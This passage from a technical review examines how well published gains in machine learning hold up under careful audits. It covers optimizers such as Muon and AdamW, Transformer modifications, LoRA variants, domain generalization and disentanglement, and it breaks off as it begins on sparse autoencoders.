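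The original version of Muon did poorly, largely because it applied no weight decay to the matrices. A corrected version performed steadily at every size but was not the best. SOAP beat AdamW in short runs but fell behind it in longer ones. AdamW also beat SOAP in a set-up close to the one SOAP's inventors had used, after Semenov and colleagues increased the weight decay, let the learning rate fall further and removed an extra term from the loss.

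Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text used for each update. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning on small models with batches of about 16,000 or 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which should favor methods that average or filter them. This could explain why AdEMAMix did well, but it doesn't fit MARS, which did poorly with small batches and improved a lot with larger ones in the experiments by Semenov and colleagues. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so the two audits do not directly contradict each other about which optimizer is best.

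Differences in tuning better explain the results at 720 million parameters, where both teams used large batches. Semenov and colleagues carried over learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 from smaller models and did not retune all of them. At 520 million parameters, Wen and colleagues generally found that values between 0.004 and 0.008 worked best. Wen and colleagues also gave Muon separate learning rates for its matrices and for the embeddings.

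The data from Semenov and colleagues support this explanation. In one experiment, they tried five learning rates up to 0.002 on a small model. SOAP and the corrected Muon both did best at 0.002, so a higher value might have been better. AdamW's best settings may have been easier to find, since the team could build on years of experience with it.

### Winning on the clock

Speedups measured in tokens ignore the time an optimizer needs for its own calculations. AlgoPerf, a public competition, measures how long each optimizer takes to reach a target score on fixed hardware. The tasks range from translation to reconstructing medical scans. Entrants may not change the networks. In one track, entrants provide a single search space for all tasks, and the organizers try several settings from it on each task. In the other, the optimizer must work without any outside tuning.

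The first round attracted 18 entries from ten teams. According to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), a version of Shampoo won the track with tuning. This is strong evidence for matrix methods, because the heavy computation in Shampoo's updates counted against it. Schedule-Free AdamW won the track without tuning. It replaces the usual learning-rate schedule with a running average of the weights, so users don't have to decide in advance how long to train.

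*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a new round without tuning, with 13 entries and nine tasks. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW won again, although it reached the target on only six tasks. The runner-up was entered as AdEMAMix but was effectively AdamW. AdEMAMix phases in its slow average gradually, and this entry did so over 500,000 steps, while the tasks lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000, so the slow average had little effect. An entry that made real use of the slow average finished twelfth. It trained quickly on the language-modeling task, in line with the results of Semenov and colleagues, but did badly on the other tasks.

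Muon came sixth. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made the targets 12% easier, it moved up to first, so it had often just missed them. They also ran 100 random settings of four optimizers on every task to see how much each depends on tuning. A score of 2 means that an optimizer typically reached the target in half of the allowed time:

| Optimizer | Best setting for each task | Best single setting for all tasks | Share kept |
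|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 | 47% |
| NAdamW | 1.51 | 0.99 | 66% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 | 42% |
| DiLoCo (AdamW with an outer momentum loop) | 1.28 | 0.79 | 61% |

Muon was clearly the fastest when tuned separately for each task, but slightly slower than NAdamW when each method used one setting for all tasks. The first column is probably too high for every method, because Kasimbeg and colleagues used the same data to pick each best run and to score it. They also estimated when runs that missed the target would have reached it. Still, the table helps explain how Muon can win a carefully tuned audit but finish sixth in a competition without tuning.

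Hyperparameters also mattered more than code. The competition included two versions of Muon, which scored 0.28 and 0.42. Moving the lower-scoring version to the other's software and dividing its matrix calculations among the processors added 0.03 to its score. Giving it the other's hyperparameters added 0.11.

Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, measured tokens and time in the same experiment. They trained two small language models and two small image classifiers with Muon and AdamW, trying 23 settings of each optimizer per task. They then ran the best settings with five seeds and used the test set only once, at the end. With equal data, Muon had a lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. With equal time, Muon still led by about 20% on images, but AdamW led by 7.0% and 3.4% on the two language models. (These percentages compare the average validation loss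 over the course of training.)

Muon lost on language because its updates took 56% to 63% of the training time, compared with about 9% for AdamW. This would be very different in a large model. The matrix calculation takes the same time however much text is in the batch, while the rest of the training step grows with it. For a square matrix with $d$ rows and a batch of $B$ tokens, five rounds of Muon's calculation add about

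$$\frac{5d}{B}$$

of the ordinary arithmetic. In the larger of the two language models, with $d = 384$ and $B = 4{,}096$, this is 47%. With 4,096 rows and a batch of 25 million tokens, it is less than 0.1%, though sending whole matrices between processors takes extra time. Akhtar and colleagues accordingly warn against applying their time results to larger models.

Even with large models, an optimizer can make more progress per step and still take longer to reach a given loss. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on diffusion models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had a lower loss after the same number of steps at every size, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less wall-clock time.

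### Models with billions of parameters

Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA ran the largest direct comparison. They trained models with 8 billion to 72 billion parameters on one to three trillion tokens. The largest were *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Muon and SOAP both reached a lower loss than AdamW, and the difference grew as the team raised the batch size from 25 million tokens to as many as 100 million. AdamW got worse with such large batches, while Muon and SOAP remained stable. This stability is useful because larger batches let a company spread the work over more processors.

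The gains on tests were less consistent. With a 30-billion-parameter model and equal batch sizes, Muon averaged 82.5% in mathematics and AdamW 79.7%, but they tied in programming. With the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon used batches twice as large as AdamW's. It scored higher in programming (63.5% versus 59.0%) but lower in mathematics (80.8% versus 84.0%). Khona and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between repeated runs, so some of these differences may be noise.

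They also did less tuning than the smaller audits. They set the learning rates so that all three optimizers changed the weights by the same typical amount, and scaled them with the square root of the batch size. AdamW might have done better at large batch sizes if they had tuned it for those sizes. At the normal batch size, however, they used an existing AdamW recipe for one of NVIDIA's own models, which is unlikely to have been poorly tuned.

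SOAP initially failed at this scale. Its public code updates the rotation only every ten steps or so, and each update leaves out the newest gradient. A model with 621 million parameters recovered from the resulting instability, but one with 8 billion did not and ended up much worse than with AdamW. Updating the rotation at every step with the current gradient solved the problem, and an improved version of SOAP then slightly outperformed Muon. An auditor who had trained the 8-billion-parameter model with the public code would have rejected SOAP because of an implementation detail.

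### Does the advantage fade with scale?

Wen and colleagues fitted curves to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. Khona and colleagues found Muon ahead in larger models, but this does not directly refute the prediction, because they trained their 30-billion-parameter model on about 100 tokens per parameter. Wen and colleagues had already found that Muon's speedup over AdamW increases with more text.

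A more direct challenge comes from Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They suspected that the speedups had faded because researchers were choosing the wrong settings for larger models. They worked out how each optimizer's learning rate should change with the shape of its matrices, so that one update changes a layer's output by a similar amount at any size. For Muon, the rule is

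$$\alpha \propto \sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{out}}}{d_{\text{in}}}},$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs. For AdamW, the learning rate should fall in proportion to $1/d_{\text{in}}$. They also reduced the weight decay as the models became wider. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without them, the advantage disappeared quickly.

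Small tuning errors can have this effect because a model's loss falls very slowly with more computation. Qiu and colleagues cite an estimate that loss is proportional to computation to the power of −0.05. On that estimate, a 1.4× speedup corresponds to a loss only 1.7% lower, and a 1.1× speedup to one 0.5% lower. A learning rate that raises Muon's loss by about 1% would therefore be enough to reduce its speedup from the 1.4× that Qiu and colleagues found to the 1.1× that Wen and colleagues found.

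This exposes a gap in the study by Wen and colleagues, who checked the predicted settings at 1.2 billion parameters against a full search for AdamW but not for Muon. If the formula missed Muon's best learning rate, they underestimated Muon's speedup. There is no evidence that the formula missed it, and only one of Muon's hyperparameters had a best value that changed with scale, which should have made its settings easier to predict. The teams also used different training data and rules for choosing settings.

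Other evidence that the advantage fades with scale is weaker than it looks. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found that the difference in loss between Muon and AdamW shrank as models grew from 30 to 600 million parameters. But loss curves flatten as models and datasets grow, so the same speedup produces a smaller difference in loss. The relevant measure is how much extra text or computation AdamW would need to catch up.

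Several companies have adopted Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in its loss. This run shows that Muon works at full scale, but it doesn't show how much slower AdamW would have been.

The evidence suggests that the advantage over Adam persists in large models. The results of Qiu and colleagues and of Khona and colleagues both support this, and the argument that the advantage disappears relies on extrapolating from models of at most 1.2 billion parameters. The size of the advantage is much less certain, because none of the language-model studies measured a speedup above 1.4 billion parameters with both optimizers tuned separately and thoroughly.

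### After fine-tuning

After pretraining a language model, companies usually *fine-tune* it before release, training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. A lower pretraining loss is of little use if the advantage disappears during fine-tuning.

Li, Gai and their co-authors found that Muon's advantage over AdamW in pretraining can reverse after fine-tuning. They did nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs, and measured how well each model learned a new task and how much it forgot of its original training. Muon always had the lower pretraining loss. After fine-tuning on mathematics questions, however, AdamW gave the better combination of learning and remembering once the model had seen enough text in pretraining. AdamW became better at 320 tokens per parameter for models with 30 million parameters, but at only 10 for those with 600 million.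 If this trend continued, AdamW would be the better choice for almost any large model that needs fine-tuning.

Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, got the opposite result with larger models. They pretrained models with 1.2 billion parameters, using the architecture, data and AdamW settings of Wen and colleagues, then fine-tuned them on a broad mixture of tasks. After pretraining on about 160 tokens per parameter, the model trained with AdamW in both stages averaged 22.0% on six tests. The model pretrained with Muon averaged 24.7% when fine-tuned with AdamW and 27.6% when fine-tuned with Muon. In a separate experiment with less pretraining text, models pretrained with Muon also tended to forget less.

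Li, Gai and their co-authors mainly compared losses after fine-tuning on one narrow dataset at a time, while Zhao and colleagues compared test scores after broad fine-tuning. Broad fine-tuning is closer to how companies train general-purpose models. But Zhao and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning across the three seeds for each score, so their results do not show how much would change with another pretraining run. The effect of model size is also unclear, since both teams used models far smaller than most commercial ones.

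### Muon's own variants

Muon is now a family of methods itself, and Khona and colleagues list ten recent variants, including AdaMuon, NorMuon and Newton-Muon. Some inventors have begun to test new variants under the audits' conditions. In *Variance-Adaptive Muon*, Li, Fan and Li (2026) divide each entry of Muon's averaged gradient by an estimate of its noise before equalizing the singular values. They used the protocols of both Wen and colleagues and Semenov and colleagues, with the settings already tuned for ordinary Muon. At 1.2 billion parameters, their simpler version reached Muon's final loss 1.33 times as fast, measured in training steps.

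That is larger than the 1.1× advantage over AdamW that Wen and colleagues found for Muon itself at this size. The baseline was well tuned, and the new method reused its settings, so it got no extra tuning. This makes the claim more credible than earlier claims of 2× speedups over AdamW with GPT-3's learning rate, but it still comes from the method's inventors.

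## What did audits of other method families find?

Researchers have audited several other families in the same way. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three designs for recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) studied networks meant to separate the properties of an image, such as color and size, without labels. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) re-ran neural networks that recommend films, songs and other items. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested methods that prepare image classifiers for new kinds of pictures.

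Four more audits concern the Transformer. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested changes to its architecture, and *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) tested newer ones. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) and *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cover LoRA, a way to fine-tune a language model with less compute.

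| Family | Audit | Methods | What was equal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent language models | Melis and colleagues | 3 | Number of weights, tuning program | The oldest design won on two datasets and tied on the third |
| GANs | Lucic and colleagues | 7 | Architecture (mostly), tuning budget | No GAN was best on every dataset |
| Disentanglement | Locatello and colleagues | 6 | Architecture, number of settings and seeds | Seeds and settings together mattered more than the method |
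| Neural recommenders | Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 12 | Data and evaluation | One clearly beat simpler methods, on one dataset |
| Metric-learning losses | Musgrave and colleagues | 13 | Network, batch size, tuning budget | The best loss led the 2006 baseline by 0 to 3 points |
| Domain generalization | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 14 | Network, image preparation, tuning budget | Small or no gains over ordinary training |
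| Transformer changes up to 2021 | Narang and colleagues | Over 40 | Hyperparameters, and either size or computation | Most did not help, but a few cheap ones did |
| Optimizers | Wen and colleagues | 11 | Models, data, tuning procedure | None was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW |
| Newer Transformer changes | Zhao and colleagues | 19 | Hyperparameters, data, computation | Two significant gains and five significant losses |
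| LoRA variants | *Learning Rate Matters* | 10 | Evaluation, tuning procedure | Plain LoRA often did as well or better |
| LoRA variants | *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* | Over 50 in its software | Software, evaluation | Tuned plain LoRA matched or beat most variants |

### Recurrent language models

Researchers usually score a language model by its *perplexity*. A perplexity of 60 means the model predicts the next word about as well as a random choice among 60 words, so lower is better. On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, an LSTM (a recurrent network design from 1997) with 24 million weights had a published perplexity of 78.4 in 2014, and a slightly larger LSTM reached 69.0 in 2016. Two newer designs then did better, with the recurrent highway network scoring 65.4 and NAS, a design found by an automatic search, scoring 64.0.

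Melis and colleagues gave all three designs the same number of weights and tuned each with an automatic search, which took about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. With 24 million weights, the LSTM scored 58.3, NAS 59.7 and the highway network 62.2. They estimated that a gap of 1.0 is larger than the noise. On WikiText-2, a dataset about twice as large, the LSTM scored 65.9, NAS 69.8 and the highway network 75.6. On a third dataset, where the models predicted single characters, the LSTM and the highway network tied and NAS did slightly worse.

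The highway network improved on its published score by only 3 points, while the LSTM improved by more than 10. Melis and colleagues think the highway network's inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, which is hard to avoid while developing a method. The choice of settings mattered about as much as the choice of design. On WikiText-2, an LSTM scored 76.3 with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned for WikiText-2. That gap is slightly larger than the gap between the best and worst designs.

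Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favored the LSTM, but another team reached 57.3 with an LSTM of the same size in the same year. The result from Melis and colleagues does not cover designs outside the family. The Transformer also appeared in 2017 and soon replaced all three.

### Neural recommenders

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues searched the proceedings of six conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 26 papers that proposed a neural network for recommending a ranked list of items. They could get working code and data for only 12. They tested each network on its original datasets, almost always with its published settings, against simpler methods, which they tuned with 50 trials each. Simple methods, such as recommending what people with similar tastes had liked, outperformed eight of the 12 networks. When the team added linear models, only one network remained clearly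 better than the non-neural methods, and only on one dataset.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach describe some of the failures in detail in an earlier version of the study, *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019). On data from the review site Epinions, they hid one item per user and checked whether it appeared among the first five recommendations. One network succeeded for 42% of users, but recommending the most popular items to everybody succeeded for 54%. Another network, SpectralCF, beat the best simple method by 50% on the data split its inventors had shared. That split did not look random, because some items were much more popular in the test data than in the training data. On new random splits, SpectralCF did about as well as recommending the most popular items.

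Weak baselines also spread from paper to paper. Most later papers compared their networks with neural collaborative filtering, a network from 2017. On a standard set of film ratings, its success rate was 54.9%, while the simplest methods reached at most 49.2% and a linear model from 2011 reached 55.9%. A later network could therefore beat this baseline and still be no better than the linear model.

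Mult-VAE, a variational autoencoder, was the partial exception. It outperformed the simplest methods by 10% to 20%. On ratings from Netflix, its first 20 recommendations included 26.3% of the relevant items, compared with 25.5% for the linear model. The two were practically equal on a score that gives more credit for relevant items near the top of the list.

The larger study is a hard test because each network had to beat the best of up to 13 competitors. The highest of that many scores is partly due to luck, and nobody could have known in advance which competitor would do best. One competitor was published in 2019, after all the networks. But the earlier study used only seven simple competitors, and they still often beat six of the seven networks. Several inventors had also used test-set scores to decide when to stop training, which inflated their published results.

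### Pruning

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found more than 20 public datasets in the recommender papers, most of them used in only one or two papers, but they could still compare methods by re-running them. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020) surveys research on pruning, which removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller or faster. The published numbers in this field were even harder to use. Two results are comparable only if both teams started from the same network, used the same data and measured accuracy at the same final size. So few papers shared these conditions that the survey could not establish which methods were best or how much the field had progressed.

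In metric learning, the published rankings were misleading. In pruning, there was no common ranking to overturn.

### Changes to the Transformer

Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 modifications to a Transformer with 223 million weights. They trained each version on text from the web, fine-tuned it on three tasks and separately trained it to translate English into German. As far as possible, they kept either the number of weights or the amount of computation constant. Most modifications brought no meaningful improvement.

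They used the same hyperparameters for almost every version because they wanted to find changes that help without retuning. This favors the original design, since the settings came from earlier work on a very similar model. As a check, they tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly. According to Zhao and colleagues, 23 of them still did worse than the baseline. This suggests that poor tuning doesn't explain the Universal Transformer's weak result, but the other methods didn't get the same check.

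Some of the successful modifications had been developed in the same software library that the auditors used. The auditors suspect that many improvements depend on details of the code. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new implementations, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct.

Several gains did hold up. Two of them came from gated layers, which transform the input twice and multiply the results entry by entry:

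$$F_1(x) \odot \sigma(F_2(x)).$$

SwiGLU and GeGLU, variants that differ in the function $\sigma$, improved results in pretraining, fine-tuning and translation without slowing the model down. RMS normalization, a simpler kind of normalization layer, improved results and sped up training. Mixture-of-experts models, which have more weights but use about the same computation per token, also did better. In line with these findings, SwiGLU and RMS normalization are now standard in model families such as Llama and Qwen, and many of the largest language models are mixtures of experts.

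Zhao and colleagues tested 19 mostly newer modifications on models with 1.2 billion weights, again without separate tuning. Their main score was the average accuracy on 12 tests. Three runs of the baseline averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. If none of the 19 modifications had an effect, at least one would still have a 62% chance of looking significant at the 5% level, so the team used a stricter threshold. By that threshold, two modifications were significantly better than the baseline and five were significantly worse.

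The two successes are less certain than this suggests. Softpick, which changes how the model distributes its attention over earlier words, gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which rearranges the normalization layers, gained 0.7. The calculation assumes the standard deviation is known exactly, but it was estimated from only three runs. Zhao and colleagues also compared three runs of Softpick directly with the three baseline runs and got a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplying by 19 to correct for the number of modifications gives 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05. HybridNorm had only one run at this size, and with 3 billion weights its training failed with all three seeds.

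However, the title's conclusion that most modifications "do not transfer" may be too pessimistic. The team trained seven of the more promising versions with 3 billion weights, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The team ran the baseline only once at that size, so an unlucky run would make all seven look better than they are. But even the smallest lead is more than four times the standard deviation measured in the smaller models. Several of these modifications probably help, even though most of their gains at 1.2 billion weights were too small to pass the stricter threshold.

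Some of the failures are hard to interpret. The tested version of hyper-connections, a method with several parallel paths between layers, left out part of the inventors' design. Sigmoid attention had a prediction loss only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its test accuracy was 32%, about what guessing would give on these mostly multiple-choice tests. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that loss is a poor guide to ability when researchers change the attention mechanism. A mismatch between training and testing conditions, such as a difference in text length, could also explain the low accuracy, because sigmoid weights do not have to add up to one and their total can vary with length.

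### Fine-tuning and reasoning

Fine-tuning every weight of a large language model takes a lot of memory. LoRA, short for *low-rank adaptation*, leaves each weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + s\,BA.$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, and $B$ and $A$ have an inner dimension of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Variants change details such as the starting values, the scaling or how the two matrices are trained.

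*Learning Rate Matters* re-evaluates ten LoRA methods with a broad hyperparameter search. Good learning rates differed between methods, so a comparison at one rate could easily favor a new variant. After proper tuning, all of them performed similarly, and plain LoRA often matched or beat the others. A few variants had small advantages, but only in particular situations.

For example, suppose a variant only multiplies $BA$ by 4. At the same learning rate, each training step changes the model about four times as much. If that rate was too low for plain LoRA, the variant will score higher, but raising LoRA's learning rate could have had much the same effect.

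*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* reaches the same conclusion in a larger study. It describes a software library with more than 50 variants and reports over 3,000 experiments on three model architectures and 22 tasks in language and image classification. LoRA and its variants were much more sensitive to the learning rate than to other hyperparameters, and well-tuned LoRA matched or outperformed most variants. Since the two studies used different collections of methods, their agreement is good evidence that under-tuned baselines caused many of the published gains.

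Papers on reasoning have an additional problem because their tests can be tiny. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-examines training recipes for mathematical reasoning, many of them based on reinforcement learning. It reports that seeds, prompts and even hardware can change scores noticeably, and that many gains from reinforcement learning were much smaller under standardized conditions.

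One popular test, the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. A model that answers half of them correctly has a standard error of about 9 points on one attempt. Averaging over many attempts reduces the randomness in the model's answers, but it cannot show how the model would do on 30 different questions.

### Domain generalization

A classifier trained on photographs and paintings may fail on cartoons. Methods for *domain generalization* use training data from several such domains to find patterns that should also hold in a new one. The baseline is ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which pools the images from all the training domains and minimizes the average error.

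The final version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compares ERM with 13 other algorithms on seven datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings of every algorithm for each test domain and repeated the study three times with new settings, seeds and data splits, training 58,000 models in all. In the first version, well-tuned ERM had beaten the best published results on four datasets by 0.8 to 2.0 points.

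Part of that lead came from replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one, which raised ERM's average accuracy by nearly 4 points. When the validation images came from the training domains, the best of the 13 alternatives, CORAL, led ERM by only 0.9 points (67.5% against 66.6%). CORAL dates from 2016 and makes the network's features have a similar mean and covariance in every domain.

When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by leaving out one training domain at a time, CORAL averaged 65.0% and ERM 63.2%. This 1.8-point lead contradicts their statement that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any of their three rules for choosing settings. They report that no improvement was statistically significant, but three repetitions are too few to detect small differences reliably. When they chose settings using validation images from the training domains, CORAL matched or beat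 ERM on all seven datasets, so its small advantage may well be real. They recommend both methods to practitioners.

The scores are similar partly because many of the algorithms include ERM as a special case. They add a penalty to ordinary training, and setting the penalty's weight to zero gives ERM, much as Adam with a very large $\epsilon$ becomes momentum.

Choosing settings is especially difficult here because researchers have no data from the new domain. Colored MNIST is an artificial dataset in which the link between a digit's color and its label changes in the new domain. A method called invariant risk minimization scored 52.0% on it, and ERM scored 51.5%. The method did much better than ERM, 67.7% to 57.8%, only when the team chose settings using labeled images from the new domain, which a real user would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a domain-generalization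 method is incomplete unless its inventors specify how to choose its settings.

### Disentanglement

Researchers studying *disentanglement* had the same difficulty in a more extreme form, because they worked without labels. If a collection of images varies only in the size, color and position of one object, a disentangled representation would describe each image with a short list of numbers, where one changes with size, another with color and a third with position. Many researchers hoped such representations would be easier to interpret and would help other programs learn from fewer examples.

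The leading methods were variants of the variational autoencoder. This network encodes an image as a probability distribution over a few numbers $z$, draws a sample from it and reconstructs the image from the sample. The best-known variant, β-VAE, minimizes

$$\text{reconstruction error} + \beta\,\text{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The second term measures how far the distribution $q(z \mid x)$ for an image $x$ is from a standard distribution $p(z)$, under which the numbers in $z$ are independent. Raising $\beta$ above 1, its value in the ordinary variational autoencoder, penalizes this distance more heavily. Other variants penalize dependence between the numbers in different ways.

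#### Why images alone are not enough

Locatello and colleagues first proved that no method can succeed at this in general. Imagine that an object's size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ vary independently and that both follow a standard normal distribution. Now define two new quantities:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

$u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and also follow a standard normal distribution. A program can sample $z_1$ and $z_2$ and draw images from them, or it can sample $u_1$ and $u_2$, convert them back into size and brightness, and draw images from those. Both procedures produce exactly the same collection of images, but the basic properties are size and brightness in the first and two mixtures in the second, each of which changes both size and brightness.

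Someone who sees only the images cannot tell which procedure produced them. A method that learns from the images alone must therefore give the same answer for both procedures, and that answer must be entangled for at least one of them.

The theorem extends this to other distributions. Take any two or more independent factors with density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ and

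$$\frac{\partial f_i(z)}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

Every new factor then depends on every old one. Disentanglement may still be possible in practice, because real images have structure and a network may happen to favor the factors that people find meaningful. But independence alone cannot identify the right factors, so any success must come from such assumptions about the data and the network.

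#### What 12,000 models showed

The team then tested six methods on seven datasets of simple images, using the same architecture and optimizer for all of them. On each dataset, they trained each method at six penalty strengths with 50 seeds per strength, which gave more than 12,000 models. The datasets came with the true factors, so the team could score each model with six published measures of disentanglement.

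On average, the method explained 37% of the variation in these scores. Adding the penalty strength raised this to 59%, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Locatello and colleagues conclude that seeds and hyperparameters seem to matter more than the choice of method. That is true of the two combined, and the seed alone mattered slightly more than the method, but the penalty strength mattered less, adding only 22 percentage points. In many cases, a bad setting with a lucky seed scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one.

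Users cannot reliably reduce the role of luck by training many models and picking the best. All six measures require the true factors, or at least many labels, and a user who had those would not need an unsupervised method. The team looked for substitutes that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, and found none that reliably identified the good models.

They also tried choosing the method and penalty strength on a dataset with known factors and using them on another dataset. They compared each choice with a randomly selected model. The choice matched or beat the random model 80.7% of the time when only the random seed changed. This fell to 59.3% when the dataset changed, and to 54.9%, only slightly better than a coin toss, when both the dataset and the measure changed.

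Stronger penalties generally made the numbers sampled from the encoded distribution less correlated, as intended. But researchers normally use the average of that distribution as the representation, and for most methods these averages became more correlated as the penalty increased.

Five of the six disentanglement measures correlated with one another, strongly on some datasets and mildly on others. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures do not always identify the same representations as disentangled and that they differ systematically.

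Locatello and colleagues also tested the promised benefit of disentanglement, that classifiers could learn from fewer examples. They trained classifiers to recover the true factors from each representation and divided the accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Representations with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. This is weak evidence against disentanglement, since the methods rarely produced well-disentangled models. The study was also limited to one architecture and simple images, and the team chose the six penalty strengths in advance, so a wider search might have helped some methods.

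These results matter for sparse autoencoders, which describe a language model's internal activations as sums of a few learned directions. Researchers hope these directions are meaningful, but here too they have no labels to check against. The theorem does not rule out finding meaningful directions, because sparse autoencoders make stronger assumptions. Researchers have known since the 1990s that independent signals can be recovered from their mixtures if the signals are not normally distributed and are simply added together. Sparse autoencoders rely on a related assumption, that only a few directions are active at a time and their effects add up. How well this describes a real language model has to be tested. Even if the assumption is roughly correct, sparse autoencoders could still have the practical problems that Locatello and colleagues found, such as the influence of the seed and the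 difficulty of recognizing a good model without labels.

### Which families get audited?

No audit in the table confirmed most of the gains that papers in its family had claimed. But this doesn't show that most published gains in machine learning are exaggerated, because researchers usually audit families they already suspect. For example, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues began their audit after other studies had found little progress in search engines and in related kinds of recommendation, and Narang and colleagues wanted to know why so few Transformer modifications had caught on.

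Suppose there are 100 families and the gains are exaggerated in 30 of them. If researchers audit 20 of those 30 and only 7 of the other 70, 74% of the audits will find exaggerated gains, even though only 30% of the families have them. Publication may widen this gap, since journals and conferences probably prefer audits that overturn a belief to audits that confirm one.

This bias affects conclusions about the whole field much more than the results for a single family. If plain LoRA matches a variant after equal tuning, the reason for running the test doesn't change that result. But the selection of methods within a family can bias results for or against those methods. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues searched whole conference proceedings rather than hand-picking papers, but they left out 14 of the 26 because they could not get working code or data. If careful researchers are more likely to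 share their code, the missing methods may have been worse than the ones tested. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose algorithms partly for their influence and published performance, which should also have favored strong methods.

Regular public tests reduce the bias, because nobody has to suspect a method before testing it. The AlgoPerf competition provides such tests for optimizers. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released their software, DomainBed, so that other researchers could add new algorithms and compare them under the same conditions.

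Audits are also less likely to record large improvements as successes. Researchers didn't need a carefully equalized comparison to notice that Transformers had overtaken recurrent networks. A very successful method tends to become the new baseline, and later papers propose small changes to it, whose gains are the easiest to confuse with the effects of better tuning. For example, SwiGLU was one of the improvements Narang and colleagues confirmed in their 2021 Transformer audit, but by 2026 it was part of the baseline in Zhao and colleagues' Transformer audit, so it could no longer count as a gain.

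## How have variants of sparse autoencoders been compared?

Interpretability researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to represent a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, hoping that each direction corresponds to a concept people can recognize. Between April and December 2024, researchers proposed five major variants, mostly citing evidence that they reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of directions. Two benchmarks have since compared SAEs on broader tests. Neither involved tuning every variant separately, so SAE variants have not yet been compared as thoroughly as GANs and optimizers.

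### More concepts than dimensions

The simplest way to interpret a language model would be to work out what each neuron responds to, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. One possible explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, which states that a model can store far more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses this hypothesis to motivate SAEs.

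An activation that consists of two numbers is a point on a plane. Three concepts can share the plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one concept is active, the point lies along its direction, and when two are active, it lies between their directions. But when all three are equally active, they cancel out and the point is at zero, as if none were active. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at once.

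Researchers train SAEs to undo this mixing. Let $x$ be an activation of the language model. The SAE's encoder turns it into a longer list of numbers $z$, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

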